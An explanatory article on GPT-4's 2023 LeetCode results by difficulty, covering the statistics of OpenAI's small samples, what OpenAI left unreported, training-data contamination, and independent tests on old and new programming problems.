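# GPT-4's LeetCode results on easy, medium and hard problems (2023)

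## What did OpenAI test, and how did GPT-4 score?

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives its scores on more than thirty exams and tests, most of them meant for people, including the American bar exam, university entrance tests, school exams in biology and history, and theory exams for sommeliers. The report also covers programming problems from the website LeetCode. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

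Programmers use LeetCode to practise the short puzzles that technology companies often set in job interviews. The site had about 3,505 problems at the end of March 2025 (Xia, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *LeetCodeDataset*). Each is small and self-contained, with no existing codebase to read or vague request to interpret. The user sees a description of the task, a few worked examples, limits on the size of the input, and some starter code, usually the opening of a function whose body the user has to write.

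### How LeetCode judges an answer

When the user submits the function, LeetCode runs it on inputs that the user cannot see and checks the outputs. It rejects the function if any output is wrong, and gives no partial credit. It also rejects code that does not compile, crashes, uses too much memory or takes too long (*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?*, 2024). LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) had to generate their own for the LeetCode problems in *LiveCodeBench*, a benchmark for language models that draws on programming contests.

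LeetCode assigns the difficulty labels. Xia and colleagues describe easy problems as checking basic syntax and simple data structures, medium ones as needing classical algorithms, and hard ones as needing complex combinations of algorithms, a mathematical insight or a special optimization. These descriptions are loose, and LeetCode seems to revise its labels occasionally. Two undated lists on pkg.go.dev disagree about *Interleaving String*, which is hard in *LeetCode in Go* and medium in *leetcode go*.

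LeetCode's *Two Sum* is an example of an easy problem. Given a list of whole numbers and a target, the program must return the positions of the two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and the target 9, the answer is positions 0 and 1, counting from zero. The obvious method is to try every pair. The list has at most 10,000 numbers, which makes at most about 50 million pairs, and a program in a fast language can check them all in well under a second. LeetCode asks for a quicker method only as a follow-up question.

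*Longest Substring Without Repeating Characters* is labeled medium in a list of LeetCode problems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. The program gets a string and must find the length of the longest unbroken stretch in which no character occurs twice. For "banana" the answer is 3, the length of "ban". Checking every possible stretch repeats a lot of work. Programmers usually use a sliding window instead, keeping one stretch without repeats and moving its right end forward one character at a time. If the new character is already in the stretch, the left end moves past the earlier copy. In "banana" the stretch grows to "ban", meets the second "a" and becomes "na". Neither end moves backwards, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the string. The method is simple, but the programmer has to know it or think of it.

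The hard example is *Count of Smaller Numbers After Self*. LeetCode supplies a list, and for each number in it the program must count the smaller numbers to its right. For 5, 2, 6, 1 the answer is 2, 1, 1, 0. A beginner could write a correct program in a few lines that compares each number with every number to its right. But the list can hold 100,000 numbers, ten times as many as in *Two Sum*, so the program may have to check about 5 billion pairs, a hundred times as many. It would eventually produce the right answer, but LeetCode stops it for exceeding the time limit and rejects it, just as it would reject a program that gave wrong answers.

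AlgoMaster's tutorial *Count of Smaller Numbers After Self* describes a faster method. The program goes through the list from right to left and, at each number, counts how many of the numbers it has already passed are smaller. A binary indexed tree gives that count without checking each of them. It keeps tallies for blocks of values of different lengths and adds up the few blocks that together cover everything below the current number. The values in this problem run from −10,000 to 10,000, so a count takes at most about fifteen additions, and recording the new number takes about as many. The total is about 3 million steps instead of 5 billion. The finished code is short, and the hard part is seeing that the problem can be turned into one of adding up tallies.

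### The scores

OpenAI reported the number of problems solved by GPT-4 and by GPT-3.5, the earlier model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The percentages, totals and intervals in this table are calculated from those counts.

| Difficulty | Problems | GPT-4 solved | GPT-4 share | 95% interval for GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 solved | GPT-3.5 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41 | 31 | 75.6% | 61–86% | 12 | 29.3% |
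| Medium | 80 | 21 | 26.3% | 18–37% | 8 | 10.0% |
| Hard | 45 | 3 | 6.7% | 2–18% | 0 | 0% |
| All | 166 | 55 | 33.1% | 26–41% | 20 | 12.0% |

The total scores depend on the mix of problems, but only slightly here. OpenAI's set was 25% easy, 48% medium and 27% hard. Xia and colleagues' dataset, which covers most of LeetCode's Python problems, is 24% easy, 52% medium and 24% hard. Reweighting GPT-4's three scores to that mix still gives a total of 33%.

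The intervals are there because these are small samples. If OpenAI had drawn another 45 hard problems, GPT-4 might have solved one of them, or six. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. The ones in the table are Wilson intervals. For $k$ problems solved out of $n$, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

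For the hard problems, $\hat p = 3/45 = 0.067$. Wilson's formula gives a centre of 0.101 and a half-width of 0.078, so the interval runs from about 2% to 18%. Unlike Wilson's formula, the simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would put the lower end slightly below zero, which is impossible for a success rate.

GPT-4 really did do worse at each step up in difficulty. The easy and medium intervals are far apart, so the drop between them is far too large to be luck. The medium and hard intervals just about touch at 18%, but checking whether intervals overlap is a crude way to compare two scores. A direct test of the difference between 21 of 80 and 3 of 45 shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred.

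GPT-4's success rate on hard problems is much less certain, because the 6.7% figure rests on only three solutions out of 45. That result is consistent with a true rate of one in forty, or of one in six. The hard problems also provide little evidence of progress from GPT-3.5. If both models faced the same 45, they differed on exactly three, all in GPT-4's favour, and two equally good models would produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The evidence that GPT-4 was the better programmer comes from the easy and medium problems. By comparison, GPT-6 Astra now passes 99% on a different set of hard problems, according to *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026).

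All of this assumes that the 166 problems were roughly a random sample from LeetCode. The intervals account for chance variation in the sample, but not for a selection that favored some kinds of problem.

### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not list the problems or say how it chose them. It also did not give their publication dates, the prompt, the programming language or the number of attempts. The appendix on methods covers prompts for multiple-choice questions and essays, the handling of images and the conversion of marks into exam scores, but has no section on LeetCode. In a general note under the table, OpenAI wrote that "we simulate the conditions and scoring of the real exam". Taken literally, this would mean using LeetCode's own hidden tests and time limits, but OpenAI did not say whether it submitted the programs to the site or ran them against its own tests.

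The number of attempts OpenAI allowed is missing, and it could matter a great deal. Researchers write pass@k for the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Jain and colleagues report pass@1, a single attempt, while *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Programming Platforms?* allowed up to five attempts per problem. As a hypothetical example, if OpenAI allowed ten attempts and GPT-4 had the same chance of solving every hard problem on each attempt, its score of 3 out of 45 would correspond to a single-attempt success rate below 1%. If the score came from single attempts instead, ten attempts under the same assumption would have solved about half of the hard problems. That second figure is surely too high, since a model that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again.

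GPT-4's training data mostly ends in September 2021, and LeetCode problems circulate online with their solutions, so the data could have included a problem from 2019 but most likely not one from 2022. OpenAI checked for contamination, meaning test problems that also appear in the training data, and reported 0% for all three levels. But without the problems' dates, nobody outside the company can compare GPT-4's scores on older and newer problems.

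The prompt and the programming language probably matter less, but they are not trivial. Jain and colleagues give the model LeetCode's starter code, and OpenAI may or may not have done the same. The same method can run many times slower in Python than in C++, which could decide whether a program passes under a time limit. Rua and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 51 times on one heavy computing task outside LeetCode. OpenAI also did not say which version of GPT-4 wrote the LeetCode programs. It used a version from 1 March 2023 for multiple-choice questions and an unfinished one from 23 February for free-response questions.

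OpenAI gave much more detail about its other contest-style test, which used Codeforces, a website that runs timed programming contests and gives participants a rating similar to a chess rating. OpenAI ran each model on 10 recent contests, each with roughly 6 problems, and allowed 10 attempts per problem. After each contest, it adjusted the model's rating repeatedly, as if the model kept re-entering the contest and getting the same result, until the rating settled. It simulated each contest 100 times and averaged the ratings. GPT-4's average rating was 392, below the 5th percentile of human participants, and GPT-3.5's was 260.

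In about half of the Codeforces simulations, GPT-4 solved no problems, which made its rating for those runs zero and pulled down the average. Its best rating on a single contest was around 1300, so the 392 is an average of very uneven results, not a level it reached consistently. Readers can identify this problem because OpenAI explained how it calculated the rating, but it gave no similar explanation for the LeetCode scores.

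### Beside the exam results

OpenAI listed the LeetCode scores at the bottom of a table, below better-known results. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th. GPT-4 reached about the 88th percentile on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and about the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school. Not all its results outside programming were strong. It scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, a score OpenAI placed between the 6th and 12th percentiles.

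GPT-4 also solved 67% of HumanEval, a programming test made up of Python tasks that each require a short function. That score falls between its easy and medium scores on LeetCode.

Unlike most of the exam rows, the LeetCode rows have no percentile. OpenAI gave no human score to compare with GPT-4's 26% on medium problems, and LeetCode's public statistics do not really supply one. LeetCode publishes an acceptance rate for each problem, and *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026), an evaluation of freely available coding models, found an average of about 57.5%. But that is a share of submissions rather than people, and users choose which problems to try and many fail several times before they succeed. The rates also do not reliably follow the difficulty labels. In the list on Hugging Face, the hard problem *Median of Two Sorted Arrays* has an acceptance rate of 43%, while the medium problem about repeating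 characters has 37%. The Codeforces rating was the only programming result that OpenAI ranked against people.

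## Why was the drop read as a limit on coding ability?

GPT-4's LeetCode scores attracted attention in March 2023 partly because they contrasted with its other results. The model had outscored about nine in ten people on a simulated bar exam but failed 42 of the 45 hard LeetCode problems. Some readers concluded that it lacked something good programmers have. Others compared it with GPT-3.5 and saw rapid progress.

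### Skeptical readings

On 15 March, the day after GPT-4's release, *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* (Capelouto, 2023), an article on the news site Semafor, listed the advanced LeetCode test among the model's weak results, along with several writing tests. The article also quoted a tweet by Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the responsible use of AI, saying that the results show a model "incapable of abstract creativity". Chowdhury was commenting on the results as a whole, not the LeetCode scores in particular.

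Contest programmers paid more attention to the Codeforces rating. Codeforces user hxu10 wrote that even a newcomer to the site could beat GPT-4, and called competitive programming one of the hardest obstacles left for the model. The post received 296 votes. The writer of one reply cited the 7% success rate on hard LeetCode problems, but suspected that GPT-4 would do better if someone first clarified the trickier problem statements. One user thought it was an overreach to expect an AI model to reach a rating of 2000, while another expected it within five years.

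A month later, cf_chat_gpt (2023) entered GPT-4 in rated Codeforces contests and reported a peak rating of 797 in *GPT-4 Rating*, about twice OpenAI's average of 392. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a peak and the other an average, and the first three of the nine contests used older models. The user also asked for four or five retries per problem and sometimes told the model which kind of method to try. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat 392 as a fixed property of GPT-4.

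The blog post *ChatGPT Fails The Coding Interview* argued that real interviews use medium and hard questions, so a good score on easy ones would not get an applicant hired.

*Humans are Still Better than ChatGPT* (Koubaa, Qureshi and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with people on 102 problems from IEEExtreme, a 24-hour programming competition. ChatGPT had up to seven attempts at each problem and received the error messages from failed attempts. People's average scores were 3.9 to 5.8 times as high as ChatGPT's, depending on the programming language. IEEExtreme entrants are a strong comparison group, because they work in teams of up to three and have chosen to spend a day on such problems.

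In *AI and the End of Programming* (2023), the science writer Brian Hayes doubted that machines were close to solving interesting computational problems on their own. He relied on his own experiments and on published studies, not on OpenAI's LeetCode scores. In one experiment he asked for a program that builds word ladders, chains of words in which each differs from the last by one letter. With a proper word list, GPT-4's program found a correct nine-step ladder from "reach" to "grasp", but it generated 219,180 strings of letters to do so, of which only 2,792 were real words. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had published a much more efficient program 30 years earlier, which starts from the word list and links the words that differ by one letter.

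Hayes noticed that the wasteful method is also the common one on LeetCode and similar sites, and suspected that GPT-4 had learned it for that reason. He asked where new algorithms would come from if language models favor the most frequent answer. His explanation is a better reason to suspect a limit than a low score, because it includes a possible cause. Even so, Hayes did not rule out language models taking over programming.

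### Readings that stressed progress

In *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) cited GPT-4's scores on easy and medium LeetCode problems as signs of improvement, but left out its scores on hard ones. Their own study covered 599 exercises from three Python courses, ranging from multiple-choice questions to projects with several files. The original GPT-3 had failed such courses completely, and GPT-4 passed them without human help. They concluded from that rate of improvement that GPT models might be able to handle almost any common type of assessment in university programming courses.

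Leaving out the hard problems matters less because the courses were introductory and intermediate. It would matter if someone used the study to predict success on problems that need an unfamiliar method.

*ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) also reported a gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have earned about 17% more points on the exam, enough to match the average student. The paper still warned against concluding that ChatGPT understood computer science, because its training data might have included similar material.

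In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to judging language models by exams designed for people. They suspected that GPT-4 had memorized some test problems, and they also argued that such exams do not measure the same thing in a model as in a person. A person who passes the bar exam has usually acquired reasoning skills that carry over to legal work, but a model has read so many similar questions that it may pass with much shallower reasoning. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how it would do the job. They recommended studying professionals who use AI tools in their work.

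The critics were mainly objecting to enthusiasm about the high scores, but their objection also weakens the pessimistic reading of the low ones. Hard LeetCode problems are a small and unusual part of programming. A model might fail them and still save a programmer hours on routine code, or solve them and be poor at maintaining a large program. Still, shallow familiarity with similar questions tends to raise a score, so a model that fails despite it does have trouble with that kind of problem.

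### The argument from the drop to a limit

The skeptics rarely spelled out how a low score on hard problems leads to a conclusion about what language models can do. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4's success rate falls steeply as problems get harder.
2. Easy problems need familiar techniques, while hard ones need an idea that the programmer has to discover.
3. GPT-4 therefore fails on hard problems because it cannot discover ideas, and not merely because it is less good at it.
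4. This inability comes from the way language models work, so better models of the same kind will keep failing.

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) came closest to making the full argument in *Evaluating GPT's Programming Capability through CodeWars' Katas*. They tested GPT-4 on exercises from the programming site Codewars, using three problems at each of its eight difficulty levels, from 8 kyu (the easiest) to 1 kyu. When a program failed, they gave the model the error messages and failed test cases. GPT-4 solved all 15 problems from 8 to 4 kyu, none of the three at 3 kyu, and one of the six at 2 and 1 kyu.

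Zhang and colleagues called this a "clear boundary" and blamed it largely on the design of the models. In their account, human programmers use intuition to produce a solution quickly, validation to test and correct it, and creative thinking to find an approach when none comes to mind. They thought neural networks supplied only the intuition. They did not think the boundary was permanent, and proposed adding components for validation and creativity.

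The overall drop in their results is far too large to be luck, but three problems per level are too few to show where a boundary lies or whether it is sharp. By the Wilson formula used earlier, three successes out of three are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 100%, and three failures with anything from 0% to 56%. They also discounted GPT-4's one success above 3 kyu because the model might have seen the problem in training, but counted two 4 kyu problems as solved despite the same suspicion.

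GPT-4's failures seem to show some ability. On one 3 kyu problem, finding the total area covered by a set of rectangles, its code passed most of the simple tests but ran out of time on the full set. On another, checking the layout of a Battleship board, its code passed the simple test but failed the complete one. All-or-nothing grading scores near misses like these as zero. But repeated feedback did not help GPT-4 with either problem, which fits the view that it was missing an idea and not just making small mistakes.

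A larger study, *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), found a more gradual decline when it compared GPT-4's success rate with the difficulty ratings of Codeforces problems. For problems from October 2010 to September 2021, the correlation was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfectly straight decline. The success rate reached zero at a rating of 2400, a level harder than about 57% of the site's problems. The paper called this a "significant limitation" of GPT-4, which is a fair description of the model in 2023 and rests on stronger evidence than three solutions out of 45. But a steady decline to zero gives no sign of a special kind of problem at which the model suddenly stops working, and it doesn't show where a better model's success rate would reach zero.

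### What one model's scores can show

Any solver of middling ability does worse as a test gets harder. A commenter called LifeScientist123 made a blunter version of this point, asking which developer could solve every coding problem in one attempt. The Rasch model, a standard tool for analyzing exams, makes it precise. For a solver of ability $a$ and a problem of difficulty $d$, with $p$ the chance of success,

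$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{a-d}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of success, so a 75% chance is 3 to 1, or 3. In this model, a given step up in difficulty divides every solver's odds by the same factor, and a given gain in ability multiplies the odds on every problem by the same factor. GPT-4's odds were 3.1 on easy problems, 0.36 on medium and 0.07 on hard. The table adds two imaginary solvers, one with odds 100 times lower at every level and one with odds 100 times higher.

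| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard | Drop from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds 100 times lower | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3 points |
| GPT-4 | 75.6% | 26.3% | 6.7% | 69 points |
| Odds 100 times higher | 99.7% | 97.3% | 87.7% | 12 points |

GPT-4's drop looks dramatic because its ability falls in the middle of the range the test covers. A weaker solver fails nearly every problem and a stronger one passes nearly every problem, so neither shows a large drop. The three solvers differ only in ability, and none of them has hit a limit.

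On the data-structure LeetCode problems in *Unmasking the giant* (2023), GPT-4's success rate fell from 35% at the medium level to 10% at the hard level, while the human rate fell only from 46% to 40%. This difference might suggest a weakness peculiar to GPT-4, but the human figures probably do not follow the same people from level to level. They are likely LeetCode's acceptance rates, which depend on who chooses to submit an answer. Beginners mostly stay away from hard problems, so the people who attempt them are better programmers, which makes the human drop smaller. A fair comparison would give the same people problems from every level.

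If there were a real ceiling, scores on hard problems would stay low across several models while scores on easy and medium problems kept rising. In March 2023 only two models could be compared, and their scores on hard problems were too close to show either a ceiling or steady progress.

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the odds of success rose from 12:29 to 31:10 on easy problems, about 7.5-fold, and from 8:72 to 21:59 on medium ones, about 3.2-fold. To illustrate what was possible, rather than to forecast, this table multiplies GPT-4's hard-problem odds of 3:42 by each of those gains, once and then twice.

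| Assumed gain in odds | Hard score in 2023 | After one such gain | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold, as on medium problems | 7% | 19% | 42% |
| 7.5-fold, as on easy problems | 7% | 35% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that hard problems respond to improvement as the others did, which anyone who believed in a ceiling would dispute. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. GPT-4's score fits a true success rate on hard problems of anywhere from 2% to 18%, and two gains from there could lead to anything from 19% to 92%. The 2023 scores were therefore compatible both with hard problems remaining mostly unsolved for years and with a model solving most of them two generations later.

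A later comparison gives some support to the assumption about odds. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which was the strongest model available by then. GPT-4o solved 61.9% of easy problems, 39.0% of medium and 9.5% of hard ones. Claude solved 91.4%, 70.5% and 28.6%. Claude's odds of solving a problem were about 6.5 times GPT-4o's on easy problems, 3.7 times on medium and 3.8 times on hard, so its advantage was about as large on hard problems as on medium ones. The paper describes both models as collapsing on hard problems, although Claude solved about three times as many of them as GPT-4o.

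## Did independent tests find the same drop, and what caused it?

Independent tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found the same steep drop from easy to hard problems. Both models also did much worse on problems from after September 2021, when most of their training data ended. These results are still the best evidence on what OpenAI's three scores measured, but they no longer show what models can do now. The best models in the test by Rua and colleagues have pass rates of 97% to 99% on hard LeetCode problems.

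### GPT-3.5 on new problems

Before GPT-4 came out, the blog post *ChatGPT Fails The Coding Interview* tested ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, on the 100 newest LeetCode problems, with three tries at each. ChatGPT solved 77% of the easy problems, 16% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. OpenAI's figures for GPT-3.5 were 29%, 10% and 0%, so the two tests roughly agree on medium and hard problems but differ widely on easy ones.

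Extra attempts could explain part of the gap. If OpenAI allowed one attempt and GPT-3.5 had a 29% chance of solving each easy problem on every attempt, three attempts would solve $1 - 0.71^3$, or about 64%, of them. The real gain would be smaller, since a model that fails a problem once tends to fail it again. For medium problems, the same calculation raises 10% to 27%, well above the blogger's 16%, so extra attempts alone do not explain the results at both levels.

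The choice of problems probably matters too. Easy problems vary widely in difficulty, and OpenAI used only 41 of them. Many of LeetCode's newest problems come from its regular contests, where the easy problem is usually a warm-up and may be simpler than the average easy problem on the site.

A larger test suggests that OpenAI's 29% is the outlier. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a single attempt at each of 354 problems from 2022 onwards, in five programming languages, and submitted the programs to LeetCode. On average, GPT-3.5 solved 52% of easy problems, 14% of medium and 0.7% of hard. If it solves 52% in one try, reaching 77% in three is unsurprising. OpenAI's 12 out of 41 is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 44%, still below 52%, and nobody outside the company can tell why its figure was so low.

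The same researchers tested GPT-3.5 on 374 older problems with the same mix of difficulty. It passed 90% of the easy problems, 71% of the medium and 40% of the hard. Some of the new problems could have been reworded old ones, which would have blurred the comparison. To check, two graduate students reviewed 142 pairs of old and new problems that LeetCode lists as similar, and found none in which the new problem was a simple rewording.

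The programming language also made a difference. On older hard problems, GPT-3.5's pass rate was 53% in Java but only 18% in C, where a third of its programs did not compile. C++, Python and JavaScript fell in between, at 42% to 46%.

### Both models on old and new problems

*Unmasking the giant* reports results for both models on the same 723 LeetCode problems in Python, 469 from before the training cutoff and 254 from after it. The paper gives separate percentages for algorithms, data structures and strings. The table combines these percentages using problem counts worked out from them, and includes OpenAI's scores for comparison.

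| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, older problems | 85% | 60% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, newer problems | 41% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI's test | 29% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4, older problems | 88% | 71% | 47% |
| GPT-4, newer problems | 66% | 32% | 7% |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's test | 76% | 26% | 7% |
| Human acceptance rate, older problems | 63% | 52% | 45% |
| Human acceptance rate, newer problems | 60% | 45% | 40% |

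GPT-4's scores on the newer problems are close to those OpenAI reported, but its scores on the older ones differ greatly, especially on hard problems, where it solved almost half.

The researchers concluded that people do better than either model on new problems and that their performance drops less as problems get harder. The acceptance rates in the human rows cannot support that conclusion. They count submissions rather than people, so someone who succeeds on the fifth try contributes a rate of only 20%. Copying raises the rates, and Hou and Ji (2024) point out in *A systematic evaluation of large language models for generating programming code* that many accepted submissions may be copies of published solutions. LeetCode's statistics don't show which effect is larger.

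### GPT-4 in contests against people

Hou and Ji instead used contest rankings, which compare participants on the same problems over the same period. They retroactively entered GPT-4 in 21 LeetCode contests and five from a similar site, GeeksforGeeks, all held after September 2021. GPT-4 ranked above the 85th percentile in 21 of the 26 contests, and it would have placed in the top 100 in three LeetCode contests with more than 18,000 participants.

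Much of the difference from OpenAI's scores comes from how the researchers ran the model. In their basic method, they gave GPT-4 the same problem up to five times and ignored any error messages. In their best method, GPT-4 could test its code on the example inputs in a code interpreter before submitting it. If LeetCode rejected the program, the researchers passed the error message back and GPT-4 tried again, up to five attempts in all. On easy problems, the five-attempt score rose from 86% to 100%. The table gives the scores for medium and hard problems; the first-attempt figures come from subtracting the reported gains.

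| Method | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, first attempt | 44% | 7% |
| Same prompt, within five attempts | 58% | 15% |
| Code interpreter and feedback, first attempt | 61% | 15% |
| Code interpreter and feedback, within five attempts | 86% | 33% |

With a plain prompt and one attempt, GPT-4 solved 7% of hard problems, about the same as the 6.7% in OpenAI's test. With tools, feedback and five attempts, it solved 33%. The percentages fit a set of about 27 hard problems, which would mean a rise from two solutions to nine. With so few problems, the exact size of the rise is uncertain, but GPT-4 clearly did better, so OpenAI's result depended on the conditions of its test.

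Even in the best setup, GPT-4's success rate fell from 100% on easy problems to 33% on hard ones. It could still beat most participants because most of them did not solve the hard problems either, and more than 40% failed even the easiest task. GPT-4 solved a third of the tasks that fewer than one in ten participants solved. Contests also rank people partly by speed, which probably helped GPT-4 because it writes an answer in seconds.

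Hou and Ji also cite an earlier test by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, in which GPT-4 solved 68% of easy, 40% of medium and 11% of hard LeetCode problems in one attempt. Three groups outside OpenAI got a similar pattern from GPT-4 on new problems, allowing for small samples.

### OpenAI's check for contamination

OpenAI checked for contamination with a text search:

1. It removed all spaces and symbols from the test problems and from the training data, leaving only letters and digits.
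2. From each problem it picked three random strings of 50 characters.
3. If any of the three appeared in a training document, it counted the problem as contaminated.
4. It then recalculated the score without the contaminated problems.

For LeetCode there was nothing to remove, hence the reported 0%.

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor called OpenAI's method superficial because it would miss a problem with changed names and numbers. They suggested measuring similarity of meaning instead. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in the text could hide a match.

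OpenAI's check has a bigger weakness for programming problems, because it searched for the text of the question and ignored the answer. Many programmers post their LeetCode solutions online without the problem text. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) warn in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* that a model may have trained on a solution even when the question is nowhere in its data. OpenAI also did not search the smaller dataset of human feedback that it used in the last stage of training, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

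So a result of 0% does not prove that GPT-4 had never seen the solutions. It is still informative, because the search was capable of finding matches. A similar one flagged 25% of HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. The text of *Two Sum* and other popular older problems appears word for word on many websites, so if OpenAI had drawn its 166 problems evenly from LeetCode's whole archive, at least a few should have matched. The most likely explanation is that most of them were too new to be in the training data. OpenAI's Codeforces problems, which came from contests it described as recent, also had a 0% match rate.

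### The evidence from dates

Within days of GPT-4's release, the machine-learning engineer Horace He tested it on some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. If the date had made no difference, the chance that all ten solved problems would be the old ones would be about one in 185,000.

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the test with Codeforces problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. OpenAI had put the end of the training data between those dates, and the problems did not become drastically harder in that week. When given only a problem's title, GPT-4 also produced a link to the contest it came from, with the round number off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so the link must have come from memory.

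*Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* covers nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems, divided into three groups by difficulty rating. GPT-4's single-attempt success rate fell in every group.

| Codeforces difficulty | October 2010 to September 2021 | October 2021 to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 81% | 12% |
| 1200–1600 | 44% | 0% |
| 1700–2400 | 11% | 0% |

Giving GPT-4 five attempts at each problem helped mainly with problems from before the cutoff. The share of medium problems solved rose to 69% for those from before the cutoff, but only to 3% for later ones.

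The same researchers compared GPT-4 with GPT-4-turbo, a later version with training data up to April 2023, and found evidence against the explanation that new problems had become harder. On the easiest group, GPT-4-turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4 on problems from before September 2021 but better on those from between the two cutoffs. Its success rate then dropped after April 2023. If the problems had become harder in September 2021, both models' success rates should have dropped then, but each model did worse after its own cutoff.

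LeetCode's acceptance rates are a poor basis for ranking people against models, but they support the same conclusion. Between the older and newer problems in *Unmasking the giant*, acceptance rates fell by only 3 to 7 percentage points, while GPT-4's success rate fell by about 40 points on medium and hard problems.

To look for a more direct trace of training data, Roberts and colleagues counted how often the names of about 8,100 Codeforces problems appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For problems from before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing a test rose only 4.5% with each step on a logarithmic scale of mentions. After the cutoff, the link between mentions and passing disappeared. The number of copies therefore seems to matter much less than whether the problem is old enough to be in the data. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles, the odds rose 48% per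 step before the cutoff, and GPT-4 solved none of the 70-odd problems from after it.

None of this means that GPT-4 was reproducing stored programs. *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?* compared a sample of GPT-3.5's programs with published solutions and found no exact copies, though six programs for older problems differed only in variable names. Another experiment in *Unmasking the giant* gave both models problems with the examples and size limits removed. This hardly lowered their scores on older problems, which suggests memorization. But they also solved between 10% and 19% of the newer problems in that incomplete form, so some of the apparent memorization must have been sensible guessing.

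### Difficulty and novelty

The tests therefore show that GPT-4 did worse on newer problems and on harder ones, and contamination explains only the first drop. On older LeetCode problems, where memory could help, GPT-4 still fell from 88% on easy to 47% on hard. On newer ones it fell from 66% to 7%. Roberts and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 was less likely to solve harder Codeforces problems, both before and after the training cutoff.

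GPT-4's odds of solving newer problems were about 4 times lower than on older ones for easy problems, 5 times lower for medium and 13 times lower for hard. One plausible explanation is that recall matters most where a model is least able to work out the answer. But GPT-4 solved only six of the newer hard problems, and the differences between these three figures could be due to chance.

Old problems probably didn't inflate OpenAI's scores by much. At its success rates on the older problems in *Unmasking the giant*, GPT-4 would have solved about 57 medium and 21 hard problems in OpenAI's set. At its rates on the newer problems, it would have solved about 25 and 3. OpenAI reported 21 and 3. The two tests may have used different prompts and versions of GPT-4, so this comparison is not proof. Together with the 0% result, though, it makes it by far the best guess that GPT-4 hadn't seen most of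 OpenAI's problems before.

The low score on hard problems was therefore real. Contamination raises scores, so it could only have made GPT-4 look better at hard problems than it was. It could have exaggerated the drop if solutions to easy problems had leaked into the training data and solutions to hard ones had not, but then GPT-4 should have scored much higher on OpenAI's easy problems than on newer ones. OpenAI's 76% is only ten points higher, a difference that could be due to chance with samples this small.

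### How the programs failed

The blog post *ChatGPT Fails The Coding Interview* suggests that ChatGPT often had the right general plan but wrote faulty code. On one easy problem, it explained a correct approach, including a special case for an input of 1, but left that case out of the program. The fix took two lines. If faulty code was the main problem, though, supplying a plan should not have helped much. A high-level solution did help a little, turning a wrong answer into a right one 19% of the time.

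*Unmasking the giant* reports that when GPT-4's programs for newer algorithm problems ran but gave wrong answers, about 65% passed no more than a fifth of LeetCode's tests, and only 3% passed more than nine-tenths. The paper concludes that these programs were far from correct, but the figures are weak evidence for that because LeetCode stops at the first test a program fails. A program that misses one special case can fail the second test and get no credit for a hundred later tests that it would have passed.

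Results from Codeforces give clearer evidence that many of GPT-4's failures were basic. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* reports that 70% of GPT-4's rejected programs gave a wrong answer on the first test, rising to about 90% for problems from 2022 and 2023. The first test is usually the example printed in the problem, so GPT-4 had been given the correct output. This helps explain why GPT-4 did so much better in Hou and Ji's contests when it could run its code on the examples.

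On new LeetCode problems, 58% of GPT-3.5's programs gave wrong answers and only 6% ran out of time. Those that ran out of time tended to pass more tests than those that gave wrong answers. They passed about half the tests before LeetCode stopped them, and 68% on hard problems.

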